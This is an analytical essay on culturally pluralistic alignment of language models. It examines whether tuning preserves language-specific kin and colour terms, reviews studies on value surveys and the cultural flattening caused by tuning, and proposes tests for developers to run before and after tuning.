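If a value survey shows that a model's opinions changed at a particular stage of training, its categories are worth checking at that stage too, because English-heavy data could affect both. But either can change without the other. Suppose a Korean woman asks an assistant whether she has to follow her older brother's advice. It might tell her that the decision is hers and refer to him throughout as *oppa*, a woman's word for her older brother. That would be a Western-leaning answer with Korean categories. Another assistant might tell her to defer to him but call him *hyŏng*, the word a man would use.

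Surveys also fix the categories in advance. A question about trust in "people" or the importance of "family" relies on the model and the respondents applying those words to the same people. The model can only pick an answer, and its answer doesn't show whom it includes in "family". Translating the survey doesn't remove the problem, just as translating an English color list into Russian would leave out one of Russian's two basic words for blue.

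A model's answers to questions about values may not match its behavior, so *PLURAL* (2026) uses open-ended dilemmas. The same gap could appear with kin terms if a model answered yes when asked whether Koreans should show respect for age, but used the neutral *hyŏngje* in every message it wrote.

Finally, surveys compare countries, and conceptual categories differ mostly by language. When Zahraei and colleagues asked questions in Arabic, models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. The models blurred differences in opinion between groups such as Moroccans and Iraqis, but this doesn't show whether they still used Arabic words as Arabic speakers do.

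Researchers could track a model's opinions and its conceptual categories together by giving each checkpoint the survey questions and a set of Korean passages that stop just before a kin term. If the opinions moved toward American ones while the model's use of *oppa* and *hyŏng* stayed the same, the Western lean would not have brought English categories with it. Tuning another copy only on English mathematics would help show whether English text can change how the model uses kin terms even when the text contains no opinions.

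## What would culturally pluralistic alignment have to preserve?

Pluralistic alignment tries to make models serve people with different values and perspectives. To preserve conceptual categories, it would above all have to keep models using each language's distinctions in ordinary writing, because few users would think to ask for them. Most remedies researchers have tested target values instead, and tuning a model toward many countries' survey answers can make its answers for those countries more alike.

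### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic.

- **Overton pluralism:** The model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** The model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone names, such as a school of thought or a culture.
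- **Distributional pluralism:** Over many replies, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

They also distinguish correct answers, which someone can verify or nearly everyone accepts, from reasonable ones, which are supported by inconclusive evidence or by a large share of people. This second distinction matters most when a speaker must choose a single word.

In a Korean woman's note to her older brother, nearly all Korean speakers would accept *oppa* as the word for him, so it is correct and there is no range of answers to present. Steering helps only by telling the model that the writer is a woman, which is a fact about her, not a point of view. Matching a population works if the population is Korean women writing to older brothers. If a developer matched all Korean speakers instead, the model would sometimes write *hyŏng*, the word a man would use.

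Suppose that 60% of Russian speakers call a certain blue chip *goluboj* (light blue) and 40% call it *sinij* (dark blue). Both names are reasonable, but a one-word answer can't contain both. Sorensen and colleagues accept that Overton pluralism needs long answers. A steerable model could imitate one speaker if the prompt included that speaker's earlier color names. A distributional model would say *goluboj* 60% of the time, which suits a researcher simulating Russian speakers but would annoy a designer who asked about the same chip twice and got two names.

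Sorensen and colleagues also compared base and tuned models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, and almost every base model was closer to people than its tuned version. For Gemma 7B, the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51 after tuning, and the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The model moved away from both countries' answers by similar amounts, so a model can lose distributional pluralism without shifting toward the West.

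### What is worth preserving?

Culturally pluralistic alignment would first have to preserve distinctions in free writing. In the birthday-message test, two models were much better at picking kin terms from a list than at writing them, and the family sees only the message. But speakers don't draw every distinction their language allows. A Korean who asks how many siblings you have says *hyŏngje*, and a model that specified relative age there would sound odd. Models should draw a distinction about as often as speakers do, in the same situations.

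The exact position of a boundary matters less, at least for color. GPT-4 separated the two Russian blues in a slightly different place from Russian speakers, which would hardly affect a description of the sky. Speakers also disagree among themselves, so no model could match all of them closely. Boundaries deserve more care when an error changes who a sentence is about. A model could have both Hindi words for a father's brothers but use *chacha*, the word for a younger brother, for an elder one, and a family reading its message would then expect the wrong uncle.

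Someone who writes in Korean should get Korean categories for words without asking. A user who doesn't know the language can't spot a wrong default, and one who does shouldn't have to correct the model every time. But a language identifies a vocabulary much better than it identifies a society. Bangla speakers, for example, include Muslims and Hindus, who use different words for some relatives. Models also already seem to infer values from language. In their five-country study of preferences, Zhang and colleagues found that some models' answers were more traditional and security-minded in Hindi than in English. A sensible default would choose words based on the user's language without inferring the user's opinions from it.

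The case for preserving variation within a culture is strongest when the user has shown which variety they speak. If a Hindu user calls an aunt by a Hindu term and the model replies with the Muslim one, it overrides the user's choice. When the user hasn't shown a variety, the most common word is usually the most helpful, and mixing in rarer ones for variety could confuse the reader.

Explaining a gap in translation takes little effort and lets the user choose the right word. But explaining a distinction is closer to recognizing it than to using it. A model could explain all five Hindi words for *uncle* perfectly and then write the wrong one in the next message, so explaining the words well is no substitute for using them correctly.

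Culturally pluralistic alignment would also have to let categories change. Some Korean Christians deliberately replaced terms that mark relative age with terms for "brother" and "sister" that don't. A model that treated an old survey as the permanent standard would count their usage as an error. But current usage is also an unreliable standard, because models write more and more of the text that records it. If assistants overuse *hyŏngje* and people copy them, the word will be more common in the text used to train the next model. Developers would need new survey answers from speakers to tell whether people or models had started the change.

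### Do imposed categories harm people?

Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, make the broadest case for preserving conceptual categories. They use "ontology" to mean a set of assumptions about what exists and what people can think or talk about. They define ontological harm as the lasting damage a system does by closing off ways of being in the world. This differs from an unfair judgment about a group because it concerns which answers the system treats as possible.

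Their main example is a picture of a tree. GPT-4o drew much the same tree, with a lone trunk, symmetrical branches and no visible roots, whether the user simply asked for a tree, said they were from Iran, or wrote in Persian. A botanist might picture the fungi that exchange nutrients with the roots, and other people see trees as relatives or givers of gifts. The researchers also put 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard. When asked what a human is, all four started from a single biological individual and offered alternatives only when the user requested them. They usually named Western schools of thought but grouped others under labels such as "Indigenous ontologies."

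These examples are suggestive but don't measure harm. Haghighi and colleagues asked each question once, used chatbots that are now old, and present the exercise as exploratory. Without drawings by Iranians for comparison, we can't tell whether the model imposed a foreign idea of a tree, since many Iranians might leave out the roots too. Their more useful conclusion is that varied ideas can be present in the training data and still not appear in the answers, which fits the finding that models recognize kin terms they don't write.

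We can recognize some harms without a theory of ontology. A false translation can misinform a family, and a wrong form of address can offend an older relative. Users of less favored languages also spend time correcting errors that English speakers never see. Models may also influence how people write. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) asked 115 Indian participants to write, with suggestions from a model, about topics such as a favorite festival. Suggestions from both a global and an Indian model made the writing more Western or exotic.

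The claim that people will lose the ability to think in their own categories has much less support. Even lifelong differences in color vocabulary have only weak and disputed effects on how people see blue. Using an assistant for a few years would probably change how people write long before it changed what they can perceive.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that protecting words would not protect anyone's way of life, because language is not culture. Agarwal and colleagues provide good evidence that the two are distinct. They compared six models built for Indian languages with six global ones, and the Indian models came no closer to Indian values or practices. Regional training sometimes even moved a model further away. Yet in the birthday-message test, one of those Indian models, Sarvam-M, wrote correct Hindi and Tamil kin terms more often than the larger GPT-OSS-120B, though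 it did worse in Korean. The two models differ in many ways, but this is what one would expect if regional training taught the words without the values. That is a reason to test for both words and values rather than neglect either.

Others worry that fixed categories turn into stereotypes. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors for five ideas, naming one of five countries or none, and told it to avoid clichés. When they named India, 17 of 20 metaphors for death described a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside it. For China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Both images are long established in those cultures, but few Indians would use the same one in 17 of 20 metaphors. When no country was named, the metaphors for death were closer to the American ones than to those for China, India or Brazil, but the metaphors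 for freedom were closer to Brazil's than to the American ones. All the answers were in English and came from one model.

This is a serious problem for instructions such as "answer as an Indian," but less so for kin terms. A Hindi speaker who uses *tau* for a father's elder brother is following a convention, not expressing a national character. The risk grows when a model uses the category to guess other things about the person, such as that anyone who says *oppa* must defer to her brother.

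Speakers also borrow words freely. Hindi speakers, for example, call some men *uncle*. A developer who removed every English loanword would be imposing a purism that speakers reject. Developers should instead compare how often the model and speakers use loanwords, and attribute only the excess to the model. GPT-4 used loanwords for far more Korean color chips than Korean speakers did.

A shared vocabulary is useful too. Hospitals in several countries may need to record family histories in the same terms, and a paint company may want one set of color names for all its markets. But someone can request a common standard for these tasks, and they don't justify using it in a birthday message. English kin terms would also be a poor choice for the hospitals, since *uncle* doesn't distinguish a blood relative from an aunt's husband.

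The hardest objection is that someone must decide who speaks for a community. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general assistant should match and leave the question open. In the preference dataset *CARE*, the main annotators were two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers. Additional annotators largely agreed with them, but two people can't represent every Arab country or dialect. A representative national sample would avoid this problem, but the majority's preferences would still outweigh those of minorities in the average.

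The problem is more manageable for ordinary words than for values, because researchers can record what many speakers say and each family decides what to call its own members. Developers still choose whose usage becomes the default, so they should publish which speakers they asked and let users override the result. Some terms also express rank or insult people, and recording that speakers use them does not settle whether an assistant should use them unprompted.

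### Tuning that makes cultures more alike

An obvious remedy is to train a model on answers from many countries. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tried this with six instruction-tuned models in *Aligned but Flattened*. They trained each model on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then asked it to answer as other respondents, described by country, age, sex, education and similar details.

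Alignment and diversity are each scored from 0 to 100. Alignment is how closely the model's answer matches the real respondent's, and diversity is how much the model's answers differ between people from different countries. On questions with ordered answers, such as degrees of trust, answers that are close but not identical earn partial credit in both scores.

After tuning, alignment rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 for every model, and to 0.5 for one version of Gemma 2, compared with 37.9 for people. On average, people used 3.6 different options per question, while the tuned models used between 1.1 and 1.7. Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data didn't restore diversity, so Western respondents were not the main cause of the decline.

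Alignment can rise while diversity disappears. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 80% in country B answer "yes," and the model can't tell from a person's description whether they will say "no."

| The model's strategy | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | 70 | 0 |
| Answer "yes" 60% of the time for A and 80% for B | 60 | 44 |
| Real people | 100 | 44 |

The first strategy scores higher on alignment because it is right for 60% of people in A and 80% in B. The second is right for only 52% and 68%, since it often gives a minority answer to someone who doesn't hold it. A score that compares one answer with one respondent therefore rewards a model for leaving out minority answers.

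This explanation is incomplete. When asked about trust in people of other nationalities, nearly all the tuned models always answered "do not trust very much," although 54% of people chose "trust somewhat." Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models chose a middle option because it was close to most people's answers. But under the study's scoring, always answering "trust somewhat" would have earned about 79 points on this question, compared with 74 for the models' answer.

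The diversity score also combines differences between countries with disagreement among individuals. If 60% of people in both countries said "yes," the countries would not differ, but two people from different countries would still disagree 48% of the time. The human score of 37.9 therefore includes ordinary disagreement among individuals, and a model could score lower without losing any difference between countries. A score of 0.5, however, means that almost no difference of either kind remains.

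The study concerns values, and it used only supervised training and English prompts. The same design could still fail when applied to words. If developers rewarded a model for matching individual speakers' kin terms without telling it how the relative was related to the speaker, the model might score best by always writing *chacha*.

### Do other remedies work better?

Preference data from many countries improved the match with national averages but lost most of the differences between countries. To build *PLURAL*, researchers took survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries and had language models turn them into about 500,000 examples, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. They then used DPO to tune a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of five countries. On a different set of cultural measures, tuning shrank the gap between the model and the target country by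 amounts ranging from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. Merely naming the country in the prompt shrank it by at most 6.3%.

Local evaluators judged the tuned model's answer more typical of their country 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not significantly better than chance. The researchers used prompts on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the tuned model's advantage may be smaller in everyday use. Although each country had its own model, the five models together kept only about 18% of the variation among the real countries, compared with 30% for supervised training on the same data.

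All the examples are in English, so they could teach a model Indian priorities about family while still using *uncle* for relatives that many Indian languages name separately. The method also copies whatever respondents believe, including that men have more right to a job than women. The researchers leave others to decide whether an assistant should express such views. Kin and color terms seldom raise that question, so they are an easier place to begin.

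Local raters have a better record on cultural questions. In *CARE*, native speakers scored answers to 3,490 questions, and the researchers tuned models on the best and worst answers. Gemma 2 9B's average score rose from 6.5 to 6.9 out of 10 in Chinese, from 5.3 to 5.8 in Arabic and from 5.1 to 5.3 in Japanese. General preference datasets with 3 to 17 times as many examples helped less. The gains extended to questions about language, proverbs and slang, the part of the test closest to conceptual categories.

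The researchers conclude that models with little cultural knowledge hardly improve. That was true of Mistral 7B, but another model that started at 3.8 in Chinese gained 1.1 points, so a model with a low starting score can still improve.

Instruction data written by native speakers avoids the distortions of translation, but it may contain less material about specific cultures than it appears to. *The Culture Funnel* found plenty of cultural content in the Aya Dataset, using a broad definition of culture. The *CARE* researchers searched the same dataset for questions specifically about a culture and kept 27% of the Chinese items, 18% of the Japanese ones and 3% of the Arabic ones. General questions in native Arabic could still teach Arabic categories, since people use kin and color terms in passing, though nobody seems to have tested this.

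The most promising general method may be to train on whole distributions of answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) gives a base model a short description of a task, followed by many answers from one source, such as a survey respondent. The model learns to predict each answer from the ones before it. Before it sees any answers, its best prediction is the distribution of answers across the population. As it sees more answers, it can narrow its predictions to fit the individual.

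They tested the method on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table shows averages for the three families.

| Model | Distance from the target distribution (lower is better) | Different valid answers in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| After Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 |

The base models often misunderstood the task and the ordinary tuned models repeated themselves, so both produced few valid answers. Spectrum Tuning largely avoided both problems, but its models had weaker general ability than the ordinary tuned models and often ignored precise instructions, such as a limit on length. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need to combine the two kinds of model or choose between them for each task.

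The results concern opinions, ratings and numbers, but the method would also suit color naming well. A training example could list one Russian speaker's names for 50 color chips. From many such lists, the model would learn how often speakers disagree about a chip and how to infer one speaker's color boundary from a few answers. For kin terms, every example would need to state the relationship. Otherwise, as with stance-distribution matching, the model might use the right mix of terms but apply them to the wrong relatives.

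*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present the different perspectives on questions with several good answers. An earlier method needed several community models and another model to merge their replies. The new training could help a model explain the Hindi words for *uncle*, but it wouldn't help the model choose which one to use.

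### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI writes in *Our approach to localization* that AI should speak local languages with local accents, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values." It adds that governments want more than systems translated into their language. A model could meet these aims and still use one word for two kinds of brother, so preserving conceptual categories would need a separate, more specific requirement.

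OpenAI handles conflicts between local norms and other goals through its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behavior. The *Model Spec* (2025) treats human safety and human rights as paramount and sets out a chain of command for conflicting instructions. Under these priorities, the choice between *oppa* and *hyŏng* raises no conflict, but a local majority's support for unequal rights would not be enough reason for a model to endorse them.

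### Checks to run before and after tuning

A developer who can't run the ideal checkpoint test in full could still compare the model's results on six short tests before and after each stage of tuning. Native speakers should write the test items, in some languages that make more distinctions than English and some that make fewer.

| What to preserve | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctions in free writing | Let the model continue Hindi and Korean passages that stop just before a kin term | The right term becomes less likely |
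| Boundaries | Ask for color names in Russian and Vietnamese, and allow compound words | The answers move away from speakers' and toward English |
| Defaults | Make the same request with and without "use the word a Korean woman would use" | The model needs the instruction after tuning but didn't before |
| Variation within a culture | Begin a message with a dialect or community term and let the model continue | The model switches to the majority's term |
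| Explaining gaps | Ask for a Hindi translation of "my uncle is coming on Sunday" | The model guesses without mentioning the other words |
| Room for change | Repeat the tests every year or two with new answers from speakers | The model matches the old answers better than the new ones |

Small changes will often be noise, so the developer should count how many passages changed result in each direction. Suppose the model completes 270 of 300 passages correctly before tuning and 252 afterward, a fall from 90% to 84%. If 30 passages went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 100 times.

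To help identify the cause, the developer should test a control copy tuned on unrelated material, and also compare how much the model's answers differ between languages with how much speakers of those languages differ. If the model's answers grow more alike across languages while each language's score barely changes, tuning is reducing differences between languages that an average score would not capture.

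The next step depends on which tests the model fails. If it uses the right term only when told to, the developer could add native examples that use the term unprompted. If it fails even when told to but can match terms to relationships in a list, a little training on that matching may restore the ability, as it did in the experiment on values. If it fails all three tests, the developer should check the base model before concluding that tuning caused the problem.
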